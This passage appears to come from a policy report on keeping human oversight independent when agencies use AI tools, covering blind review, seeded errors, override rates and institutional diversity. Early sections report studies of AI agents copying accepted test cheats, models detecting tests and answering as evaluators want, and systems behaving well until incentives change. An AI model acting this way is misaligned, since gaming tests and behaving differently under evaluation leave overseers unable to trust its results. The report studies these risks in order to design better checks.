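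Rejecting the cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, but also that any visible cheat shows other agents a method that works. A warning from an honest agent helped more, cutting cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84.

If the same happens in other kinds of work, separate AI agents could acquire the same skew without a common aim. One wrong finding that passes review could become a precedent for every agent that reads it. Vaid's results give some reasons to think this isn't inevitable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none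 cheated on the second. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

Neither study shows a deployed examination tool skewing findings for its own ends.

### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can reply that ordinary bias and human decisions explain the known cases, so an agency need not suppose that its tool has aims. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias and variance, much as Kahneman divides human error into bias and noise. A system that steadily pursued the wrong aim should show mostly bias, but variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. The researchers expect advanced AI's failures on hard tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit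 of a wrong aim.

This is only partly reassuring for an inspection agency. Larger models' errors became more consistent on easy questions, and much of what examiners read is routine. The researchers also believe their tasks had well-chosen objectives, and they worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve when developers train for a poor proxy. Even a random error is shared if three reviewers read the same summary, although such errors would not push the agency's findings in one direction.

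Broader reviews are also cautious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds emerging support for strategic deception and reward hacking, but rates the present case for loss of control as weak. It attributes the weakness to immature testing methods and does not conclude that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to determine whether the tendencies seen in today's systems would develop into loss of control.

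### When the same checks are enough

An agency can act without settling this dispute, because it needs much the same checks either way. To find any kind of skew, it has to compare a sample of findings with answers that don't come from the tool. It can also plant known mistakes in the work, called seeded errors, to measure how often examiners defer, whatever caused the tool's errors.

The cause matters more when the agency tries to repair the tool. Once the agency has measured an inherited bias, it can correct for it. If the skew came from training the tool to produce answers that get accepted, penalising only the newly discovered errors could move the problem to places examiners still don't check, so the supplier has to change what it rewards. If the tool has learned to do whatever its grader rewards, Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may teach it what scores well in particular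 settings without changing the underlying tendency.

The checks can fail if a tool behaves differently when someone tests it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can now often detect tests, which makes the results less trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

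Suppose a tool misses 5% of violations in real work, and an agency tests it on 200 cases with known violations. If the test cases resemble the real ones, a tool with an ordinary bias will miss about ten. A tool that recognises 90% of the cases as tests, and gets all of those right, will miss only 0.5% of the violations, or about one, and there is a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) that it will miss none. A larger test would not solve the problem, because it would give the agency a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate, not of the 5% rate in real work.

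The agency can avoid this by picking real cases at random after the tool has finished with them and having someone judge the original evidence. The tool's output then cannot depend on whether the agency chose a case for checking. This works whether the skew comes from inherited bias, training towards a proxy or a system with its own aims.

However, it measures only how the tool behaves under present conditions. Christiano describes a scenario in which systems behave well until a crisis changes their incentives, and years of accurate findings would not rule this out. An agency can prepare for that scenario as it would for an ordinary breakdown, by keeping enough people who can examine cases without the tool.

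## Checks inside an agency that keep judgements independent

Staff who can examine cases without the tool are useful even before a crisis, because an agency can compare their findings with those of colleagues who use it. How much the agency learns depends on when these staff see the tool's output, how many cases they examine and what happens when they disagree with its output.

### Judging before seeing the output

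An agency can require each examiner to record her own finding before she sees the tool's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of this rule that adds a tiebreaker. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers worked out how this method would have performed on 10 existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting which offenders police would arrest again. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had worked without AI. They compared the results with the final decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

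The independent method was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with an explanation. It did worse in three, all of them about fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could barely tell from genuine ones. The weakest performers benefited most, as their cases were 8 points more accurate than with AI advice, compared with about 2 points for the strongest.

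The method needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 1,000 files would take between 1,200 and 1,490 human judgements. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for the tiebreaks. For many agencies, the greater burden would be having the first examiner read each file unaided. The UK's asylum caseworkers, for example, would lose most of the 23 minutes per transcript that AI summaries saved them in the pilot.

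### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

The AI was right in 77% of cases, and the independent method did well mainly because it used those right answers better. When the AI was wrong, the method was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice, and 17 points less often than people without AI. The difference comes from how each approach settled disagreements.

| When a person's own answer differed from the AI's | Share of all cases | Advised people ended up right | Tiebreakers were right |
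|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People shown the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The tiebreakers had no answer of their own to defend, but they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. On a yes-or-no question, the tiebreaker method corrects a wrong AI answer only if two people in a row reject it. If each person has an independent 80% chance of rejecting a wrong answer, the method corrects 64% of the AI's errors, compared with 80% for one person working alone.

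This weakness is hard to see in average accuracy, and it becomes harder to see as the tool improves. Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the differences in the study still hold. Compared with AI advice, the independent method would get about 99 more of those 950 cases right and about 6 fewer of the other 50. Its average accuracy would be about 9.3 percentage points higher, but it would let more of the tool's errors through. An agency that wants to catch those errors should measure how many of the tool's wrong outputs someone contradicts.

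The first judgement does fairly well on that measure. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and the first person's blind judgement disagreed with it in more than half of these (13% of all cases). The vote then overruled about half of these correct disagreements. An agency could keep the blind first judgement but settle disagreements by going back to the evidence, and record each one even when the tool turns out to be right. That would take time, because for every 13 disagreements that caught an AI error, there were 21 in which the person was wrong.

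The advised people in this study may also have been unusually hard to sway. In six of the 10 datasets, they had judged the same cases without AI before seeing its advice, as the rule asks examiners to do. Someone who starts with an AI summary has no earlier judgement of their own. If advised people had abandoned a correct answer more than 53% of the time, instead of 20%, the independent method would have caught more of the AI's errors than they would have. In the three-layer example, where examiners follow the tool 90% of the time, an aided examiner catches only 8% of the violations that the tool misses.

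### Random blind review

An agency that can't afford a blind judgement on every case can get one on a random sample. In a blind review, someone who hasn't seen the tool's output examines the original evidence in a finished case. If a share p of the files contains a certain error, and the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, the chance that n files reveal at least one is

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the agency therefore needs

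n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pc)

If 1% of files contain the error and a blind reviewer catches it in 80% of the affected files she reviews, pc is 0.008 and n is 373. A reviewer who reads the tool's output first, and follows it as often as the examiners in the three-layer example, catches the error in 8% of affected files and needs to review ten times as many files.

| Share of files with the error | Files a blind reviewer needs | Files a reviewer who sees the output needs |
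|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 748 |
| 1% | 373 | 3,744 |
| 0.1% | 3,744 | about 37,400 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the agency, so blind review takes the least reviewer time per case at large agencies. If each review takes three hours, one person can review 373 files in about two thirds of a working year, whether the agency handles 20,000 cases or a million. A reviewer who sees the tool's output would need more than six years to have the same chance of finding the error.

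Finding one missed violation isn't enough to show a systematic error, because it looks like an ordinary lapse. To have a 95% chance of finding at least three, the blind reviewer needs to check nearly 800 files. She also makes mistakes. If she wrongly disputes 2% of sound findings, a sample of 373 files will produce about seven false disputes and about three real ones, and someone has to re-examine the evidence to tell them apart.

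The agency can learn more from each review by sampling more of the cases where an error would do the most harm, such as plants the tool rated low risk, as long as every case keeps some chance of selection. A second AI tool is a poor substitute for the blind reviewer if it makes the same errors as the first. Human reviewers can also share a blind spot, which a larger sample won't fix, as the US tax agency's experience suggests.

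### Random tax audits

The IRS has checked random samples of tax returns since 1964. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007), one round of the IRS's current programme selected about 46,000 people and examined 41,000 of them in detail, face to face. The programme's audits let the agency estimate how much tax people fail to pay and helped researchers trace the racial disparity.

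The sample has since become much smaller. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the annual number at about 45,000 returns for 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS blames declining resources. The reduction matters most for small groups of taxpayers. The programme used to audit more than 2,500 claimants of the tax credit for low-income workers each year, and now audits fewer than 500. If an error affects one claimant in 1,000 and auditors catch 80% of such errors, 2,500 audits have an 86% chance of finding at least one case, while 500 have a 33% chance.

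AI now helps to choose the sample too. For 2021, the IRS used AI models to sort returns into groups and drew 1,500 at random from those groups, so that every return had a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax. Examining those 2,500 may uncover more unpaid tax, but the random sample protects better against a mistake in the models because it includes returns for which they predicted little change in tax. In an update to its report, GAO said that by May 2025 the IRS had paused work on a process for validating these models because of competing priorities.

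Even full audits miss a lot of unpaid tax. Some auditors find more than others on similar returns, so the IRS estimates what its best auditor would have found and raises the total to match. For 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Officials told GAO that the true figure could be higher if all auditors miss certain kinds of underreporting.

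A shared tool could make the adjustment fail. Suppose the best auditor finds $10,000 on a certain kind of return, and a typical colleague finds $5,000. The IRS would roughly double the colleague's figure. If both began to follow a tool that led them to the same $5,000, the difference would disappear, so the IRS would make no adjustment and would conclude that its auditors were finding everything.

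One remedy is to use reviewers with different training. In an IRS pilot, two groups of examiners separately reviewed returns reporting more than $30 million in income. Specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different possible problems than the usual random-audit examiners did. Comparing the groups' findings reveals what each was missing, even if neither group is better.

Random audits are also slow. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Its projections for 2022 still drew on audits of those older returns, according to *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* by Barry Johnson, who set up a research programme at the agency. An update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared by April 2026. The agency's use of AI has grown quickly, to 126 applications in use or development by June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial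 Intelligence* (2026). The research group behind the random audits lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. To detect drift in a tool, an agency would need results within months, even if that meant smaller samples and simpler cases.

### Seeded errors

Blind review looks for errors the tool has made. An agency can also plant errors of its own, called seeded errors, to test whether examiners would notice one. Many airports run such tests throughout the day. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software adds a stored image of a gun, bomb or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The security officer presses a button if she sees a threat, and the system immediately tells her whether it was planted. Officers who miss too many planted images must have more training.

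*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) tested whether officers' scores on planted images predict how well they find real objects. The study covered 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 officers at one airport over four years, and almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. The officers detected 88% of the planted images. Those with better scores also did better in the covert tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in an officer's score raised the odds of passing a test by almost half.

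But officers caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. One possible reason is that the planted images can look artificial. In the earlier study, officers judged that 34% of them contained visual flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such flaws seem to explain little of the gap, though. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated that removing badly aligned images would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Officers may also come to recognise images they have seen before. Scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity.

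Tests by outsiders can give far worse results. In 2015 TIME reported that undercover government testers got weapons and other banned items past US airport staff in 67 of 70 attempts. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". These testers could exploit weaknesses anywhere in the checkpoint, including body searches, so the figures aren't comparable with scores on X-ray images. But they suggest that an agency should let someone outside the unit design some of its tests. In the US, the inspector general's office has had this role. Roth told the Senate in *Frustrated Travelers* (2016) that the office had done eight covert audits of airport screening.

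To adapt the method to an AI summary, an agency could delete a complaint that it knows to be important and see whether the examiner finds it in the file. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a similar proposal by the consultant Leigh Coney, who wants companies to plant errors in AI outputs and share the results anonymously with the whole team. If the agency also knows how often examiners find such complaints without the tool, it can estimate the follow rate:

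follow rate = 1 − (share caught with the tool / share caught without it)

If examiners catch 80% of such complaints without the tool but only 40% when the summary leaves them out, the follow rate is 50%. If they catch only 8% when the summary leaves them out, the follow rate is 90%. The agency could also give the same altered summary to several examiners separately, to see whether they all miss the same things.

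Seeded errors measure an agency's performance better than an individual's. At the airport, officers had to see about 100 planted images before their scores could roughly separate strong performers from weak ones, and decisions that affected someone's job required several times as many. An inspector who makes 50 visits a year, with errors planted in 3% of her files, would see only one or two. But 200 such inspectors would together see about 300 a year, enough to estimate the agency's catch rate to within about 6 percentage points.

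Planting errors also directly helps examiners notice real ones, because it makes errors less rare and people are more likely to overlook things that rarely occur. But a planted error could affect a real case. Airport officers must look at the bag again without the planted image, and an agency would similarly have to restore the full summary and have the examiner reconsider before her finding took effect. Buser and colleagues also warn that officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. And people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so an agency that doesn't suspect the tool of ignoring handwritten complaints won't test whether examiners notice.

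### Override rates

The easiest check is to count how often examiners reject the tool's output. Case management software can record this automatically, and managers can set a target for it. But this override rate depends on both the quality of the tool and the attention of the examiners, and it doesn't separate the two.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An examiner who accepts them all has an override rate of 0%. A second examiner, who rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and none of the right ones, has a rate of 4%. A third, who rejects 40 right outputs and none of the wrong ones, also has a rate of 4%, although she leaves all the tool's errors in place and adds 40 of her own. A target of 4% would therefore not distinguish the most accurate of the three examiners from the least accurate.

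Mistaken overrides are common in practice. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people kept their own answer against correct advice in about 14% of all cases, and against wrong advice in about 10%. More than half of their overrides were therefore mistakes, and an agency that took every override as proof of careful oversight would have counted those mistakes as good judgement.

The override rate doesn't measure omissions, because an examiner can't reject a complaint that the summary never mentioned. The rate can also change when examiners' behaviour hasn't, as it would have at ICE when the agency removed the option to recommend release. Still, a sudden change is a good reason to look at some files. If overrides double in the week after a supplier replaces its model, the new model may be worse. If overrides fall slowly while the tool stays the same, examiners may be losing the habit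 of checking, as Stein predicts, or they may have learned when to trust the tool.

An agency can tell these explanations apart by checking a random sample of overrides and a random sample of acceptances against the evidence. This gives separate rates for how often examiners reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones. Coney suggests also comparing how confident reviewers say they are before and after they check the AI's work. Reviewers who are very confident and often wrong probably need help more than those who rarely override the AI.

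### Periodic work without AI

Working without the tool at regular intervals keeps examiners in practice and shows the agency how well they would manage alone. Other checks also depend on examiners' ability to find errors themselves. If lack of practice reduced a blind reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 60%, she would need to review 498 files instead of 373 to have the same chance of finding an error that affects 1% of files.

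The evidence that this would preserve skills is indirect. Berger and colleagues cite early studies in education, some of which found that people who relied on AI learned less. Others found benefits when people used AI only some of the time or tried to solve a problem themselves first. Among the Chinese medical trainees, those who lost the AI halfway through did better afterwards than those who had never had it. But they had used it for only 15 scans, so their results don't show how five years of use would affect examiners.

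An agency can also detect a skew in the tool by choosing at random which cases are handled without it. Suppose inspectors find violations on 12% of visits without the tool and 10% with it. Because the visits were assigned at random, the gap can't come from inspectors choosing to use the tool at cleaner plants. The agency would still need to check some files, because the tool might be preventing false charges instead of hiding violations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, it would need about 3,800 visits with the tool and 3,800 without it. The FDA, with more than 17,000 inspections a year, could manage that, but a small agency could not.

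Comparing examiners' findings with and without AI is misleading if managers choose the cases. They may save the easy ones for days without AI, to avoid a backlog, and examiners will then seem to do well unaided. Examiners may also take more care when they know somebody is measuring them. And if they have used the tool for years, they may make the same errors without it, so the two sets of findings match even though both are wrong.

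Blind reviews take up time that the agency bought the tool to save. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives American Banker the hypothetical example of an AI system that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He also expects companies to reduce the number of human checkers over time to save money. The agency could limit the extra time by having examiners do blind reviews during the hours they work without AI, so that the reviews keep them in practice as well as test the tool.

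### Which check catches what

No single check covers every way a tool can fail. In the table, a skew that varies under testing is one that shrinks or disappears when the tool detects a test. The entries are for checks done by people who read the original evidence and do not all miss what the tool misses.

| Check | Bias | Drift | Omission | Skew that varies under testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | Catches it if the agency investigates disagreements instead of only voting on them | Catches it if someone tracks disagreements over time | Catches it, but the examiner loses the time a summary saves | Catches it, because the tool is doing real work |
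| Random blind review | Catches it and measures how common it is | Catches it if the agency repeats the review often | Catches it | Catches it if the agency picks cases after the tool has finished |
| Seeded errors | Show whether examiners would notice a known bias, not whether the tool has one | Show whether examiners' attention is fading, not whether the tool has changed | Show whether examiners notice missing facts of the kinds planted | Do not catch it, because they test people and not the tool |
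| Override rates | Weak, since examiners may accept the bias or reject correct outputs | A sudden change is a reason to investigate | Do not catch it | Weak, for the same reason as bias |
| Periodic work without AI | Catches a large bias if the agency assigns many cases at random | Catches it slowly | Catches it if omissions change enough findings | Catches it if the tool can't tell which cases the agency will compare |

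## Diversity between institutions, and what it costs

An agency that neglects those internal checks may still have a watchdog to catch its errors, but the watchdog may be using the same tool. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, and its Office of Inspector General (OIG) investigates them independently. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examines how clinicians use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Staff had shared 135 prompts for these tools with colleagues, including 56 for writing clinical notes. In an appendix, the inspectors disclose that they also used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, documents and other evidence for the review. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the office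 also uses Copilot Chat for audits of healthcare facilities.

The inspectors took more care than VA asked of its clinicians. They used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, compared the output with the source material, and did not make AI the main basis for any decision. They also criticised how VA managed a tool that both they and the clinicians used, finding that it had provided the chat tools without the safeguards it applies to Ambient AI Scribe, a purpose-built program that drafts notes from the audio of appointments.

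But comparing an output with its sources catches false statements better than omissions, since every sentence in a summary can match the transcript even if a nurse's remark is missing. VA OIG cites research on AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented and 44% of those inventions were serious. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Serious inventions and serious omissions were about equally common, at roughly 0.7% of the output and 0.6% of the relevant sentences.

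The tool's errors could also reach inspectors through the evidence they review. VA OIG (2026) noted in a January memorandum that staff can use the tool's output to support medical decisions, and VA cannot identify which records AI helped to write. The inspectors searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found none that mentioned AI. An inspector who checks a Copilot summary against a patient's record may therefore be checking it against a note that Copilot drafted. There is no evidence that this has led to a wrong finding, and VA plans to issue guidance and improve monitoring by April 2027.

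### How concentrated government purchasing is

US government purchasing of AI looks varied. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) describes an official inventory of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. Versions of Copilot accounted for 102 of them, more than any other product but under 3% of the total. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 25, but the administration later ordered agencies to stop using it, which removed one supplier from all of them at once.

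The 3% probably understates Copilot's role. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, has agencies report common commercial products in a separate, consolidated list, because itemising every use would be impracticable. In its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the US trade commission (USITC) reported only commercial products and named Copilot for summarising meetings, sorting email and drafting documents. Examiners are most likely to encounter AI in everyday tasks like these.

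Central purchasing has given US officials more choice, but it has also offered most of them the same few products. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, negotiates as if the government were one customer. It had reached technology deals with more than a dozen companies by January, according to Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). In September, GSA said its AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, and announced a 27-month deal with OpenAI at half price. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that millions of employees have used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that they may keep using these tools out of habit after the cheap deals expire. Suppliers also influence what agencies buy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found cases in which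 industry introduced AI to agencies that had set no specific requirement for it.

British officials worry more openly about dependence. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in government* (2025) raised concern that a few large companies dominate the AI market. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) concluded that the public sector depends on a small number of technology providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable with this". The tax authority, which examines taxpayers' records, was rolling out 29,000 Copilot licences in April (Horton, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, 2026). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wants a strategy to diversify suppliers (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). A minister's answer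 accepts the need to reduce over-reliance but leaves contracting to each department (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026), so nobody is responsible for checking whether an overseer and the body it oversees have bought the same product.

In November 2026 a Microsoft outage showed that many British institutions depend on one supplier. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that hospitals, police forces and government agencies lost email and Copilot together, and that courts delayed or cancelled hearings. Staff noticed the outage because their software stopped working, but they would have much less reason to notice an error if Copilot kept running and gave all of them the same wrong summary.

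None of these figures measures how much work each model does, and a product's name doesn't always identify the model behind it. Market shares can also mislead about how often a watchdog and its agency share a supplier, because the two are not a random pair. If three suppliers served 50%, 30% and 20% of public bodies, two bodies chosen at random would share a supplier 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). But VA, for example, provides Copilot Chat to all its staff, which may be how its inspectors came to use it.

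### Separate names on the door

Before the financial crisis of 2008, three companies rated most US mortgage securities: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. They had separate offices, staff and models, but the banks that issued the securities paid all three, and all three relied heavily on records from years when house prices had risen. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Its rivals made much the same mistake, so investors learned very little by checking one rating against another.

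Institutions err independently only to the extent that the causes of their errors differ. A simple model treats an institution's error as the sum of unrelated parts, such as an error from its data, one from its AI model, one from its staff's training and one that is all its own. The error correlation between two equally accurate institutions is then

variance from the parts they share / total variance

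Suppose data cause 40% of the variance, the AI model 30%, training 20% and local accidents 10%. The formula used earlier for examiners then gives the effective number of independent institutions.

| What two institutions share | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Data, AI model and training | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Data and training | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| Training | 0.2 | 1.67 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 |

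The percentages are invented, but they show why adding a second supplier can help less than expected. Changing the AI model while keeping the same data raises the pair's value from the equivalent of 1.05 independent institutions to only 1.25. Real suppliers would add even less, because their models tend to make the same errors. Getting separate data often means going back to the source, for example by interviewing a patient instead of reading the patient's file. Using a different method helps in a similar way if it draws on different evidence, as when one body reads records and another makes unannounced visits. Training is harder to separate, because watchdogs often recruit from the agencies they watch.

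Incentives are hard to fit into the model because they affect what an institution does after it has seen an error. An agency that takes fees from the firms it inspects has a reason to doubt bad news about them. Even a watchdog with different data and tools is of little use if its budget depends on the goodwill of the agency it criticises.

### Why overlap can help or fail

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that overlapping agencies, which reformers often treat as waste, can make government more reliable. Engineers make reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares, such as a car's second brake circuit, and Landau saw the same principle in the way the US constitution divides power among branches and levels of government. As with examiners, two bodies that each miss 20% of violations would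 together miss only 4% if their misses were unrelated. Merging them may save a lot of money, and the minister who does it may not notice any loss for years.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the nuclear security scholar Scott Sagan explained how such protection can fail at nuclear sites, even with more guards. One danger is a single cause that defeats every layer at once, as a flaw in a shared AI tool would. Adding guards can also introduce a new cause of failure. If each guard has a 1% chance of secretly working for thieves, the chance that at least one of ten does is almost 10%.

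Sagan's second danger is that each body relies on the other. An inspectorate that catches 80% of violations alone may relax once a second one covers the same plants. If both relax until each catches 50%, and their misses are independent, they catch 75% together, which is worse than one inspectorate working alone. The second inspectorate improves detection only if each still catches more than about 55%. The experiment with pairs of image inspectors is reassuring, since the pairs still did better than individuals. Sagan's third danger is that people take more risks because they feel protected. An agency might drop its blind reviews because an inspector general exists, while the inspector general assumes that the agency is still doing them.

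Shared rules can also lead separate regulators to make the same mistake. The law professor Roberta Romano made this argument about banks in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). The international Basel agreements tell national regulators how much capital banks must hold against losses. Under the original rules, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company but only $4 for every $100 of home mortgages, and later rules required $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to hold large amounts of mortgages and mortgage securities. If only one country had misjudged that risk, its banks would have suffered most, and regulators elsewhere could have learned from the mistake.

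The case for common rules is that a lenient country can attract business, and its failures can then spread to other countries. In response, Romano proposed letting countries depart from the Basel rules if other regulators review each departure and monitor its effects. Governments could likewise set common standards for testing AI tools and recording their use, which would make institutions easier to compare, without requiring every institution to use the same tool or method of review.

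### Two agencies with overlapping remits

The collapse of Washington Mutual, a large US savings bank, shows that a second agency is valuable and that the first can easily obstruct it. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured its deposits, had backup powers to examine it. In 2008 the FDIC judged the bank to be in worse condition than OTS did. OTS resisted the FDIC's lower rating until a week before the bank failed that September.

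The two agencies' inspectors general reviewed the episode together in 2010 and found that the agreement between the agencies was circular, because the FDIC had to show that a bank was risky before it could get full access to the information it needed to show this. OTS also had a financial interest in the bank, whose fees supplied more than a tenth of OTS's revenue. The overlap produced an independent judgement, which a shared tool would not have done, but the FDIC could not act on it in time.

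When two agencies oversee the same firms, the public pays for a second set of examiners and the firms pay to answer both. Oversight can also be unequal if two agencies cover one company and only one covers its competitor. US lenders could change regulators by changing their type of licence, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. After a failure, each agency can blame the other. A written rule about who decides when they disagree would reduce that problem, but if the rule always favours one agency, that agency can treat the other as an adviser and ignore it.

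For AI-assisted work, the second agency needs the original evidence and the right to examine it without first proving that something is wrong. If the FDIC had relied on summaries written by OTS's software, it might never have disagreed.

### A standing unit that works without AI

Unlike examiners who do the periodic work without AI described earlier, the staff of a standing unit never use the tool, so they can't slowly pick up its tendencies. The nearest precedent is a small unit that Israeli military intelligence set up after the surprise attack of 1973 to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took the country by surprise. That failure shows that a right to disagree guarantees little, though it doesn't prove the unit useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

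A unit that examines cases has an advantage over one that argues about forecasts, because it can point to a specific missed complaint or unsafe machine. It should usually check finished cases instead of replacing the normal examination. In the three-layer example, an unaided examiner missed 20% of violations and an aided one missed 6.5%. If the unit alone examined a random 2% of plants without the tool, the communities near them would get weaker protection for the sake of the agency's measurements. Adding the unit's examination to the normal one would avoid that loss of protection, but the agency would pay for both.

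The main long-term difficulty is staffing a unit that works without AI. Every year fewer recruits will have learned the job that way, and ambitious staff may avoid slow work that mostly confirms what colleagues have already found. Agencies could share one unit to spread the cost, though its staff would then know each agency's rules less well.

At VA, a unit that read patients' records without AI would still depend on notes that a chat tool may have drafted. Until VA can identify those notes, the unit would have to speak to patients or find other evidence from before the note to be sure of an independent judgement. Managers would also have to decide whose finding stands when the unit disagrees with the original examiner. If the unit can overrule examiners, they may leave the hard cases to it, but without that power the agency may hold two contradictory findings about one plant and have nobody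 responsible for resolving them.

### Appeal bodies that judge afresh

Some appeal bodies ask only whether the first decision was reasonable. Others judge the case afresh, which makes them much more likely to reject an error that the whole agency shares. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme was a large-scale test of this. From 2015 the government used software to compare welfare recipients' reports with tax records. The calculation often spread a year's income evenly across fortnights, a mistake much like the averaging that caused many false fraud findings in Michigan. The government then demanded repayment from people whose earnings had been uneven.

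In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, found that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal such rulings to a level of the tribunal that published its decisions, and it kept using the method until November 2019. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) criticised the department for failing to act on the tribunal's decisions.

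The tribunal was independent enough to find the error within two years of the scheme's start, but one person's successful appeal did not lead to corrections in everyone else's case. A law could require an agency to publish such rulings and to recheck similar cases when several appeals fail or succeed for the same reason. This would have cost far less than the repayments that followed.

Fresh judgement is expensive, because somebody has to gather and hear the evidence again. It also favours people with the time, confidence and help to appeal, so two people with identical false debts can end up with different results. An agency may take less care if it expects the tribunal to correct its mistakes, which is Sagan's second danger. Tribunal members should receive the whole file, with anything AI wrote marked, so that they stay independent of the agency's AI tool.

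### Researchers and journalists with raw data

Outsiders can look for patterns that no single appeal would reveal. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica journalists obtained from public records the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Courts there used a program called COMPAS to estimate who would commit another crime. Among defendants not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

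The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score predicted new arrests about equally well for both groups. Both claims were largely right. Researchers then proved that when two groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect score generally can't be equally predictive and produce false alarms equally often for both. They could settle this because ProPublica had published its data, whereas a finished audit report from the county would have contained whichever measure its author preferred.

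But access to raw data does not guarantee independence. Everyone in this dispute used arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If police arrested one group more readily for the same conduct, the same error entered the program and the analyses by its developer and its critics. Data on the original conduct would have helped more than another analysis of the arrests.

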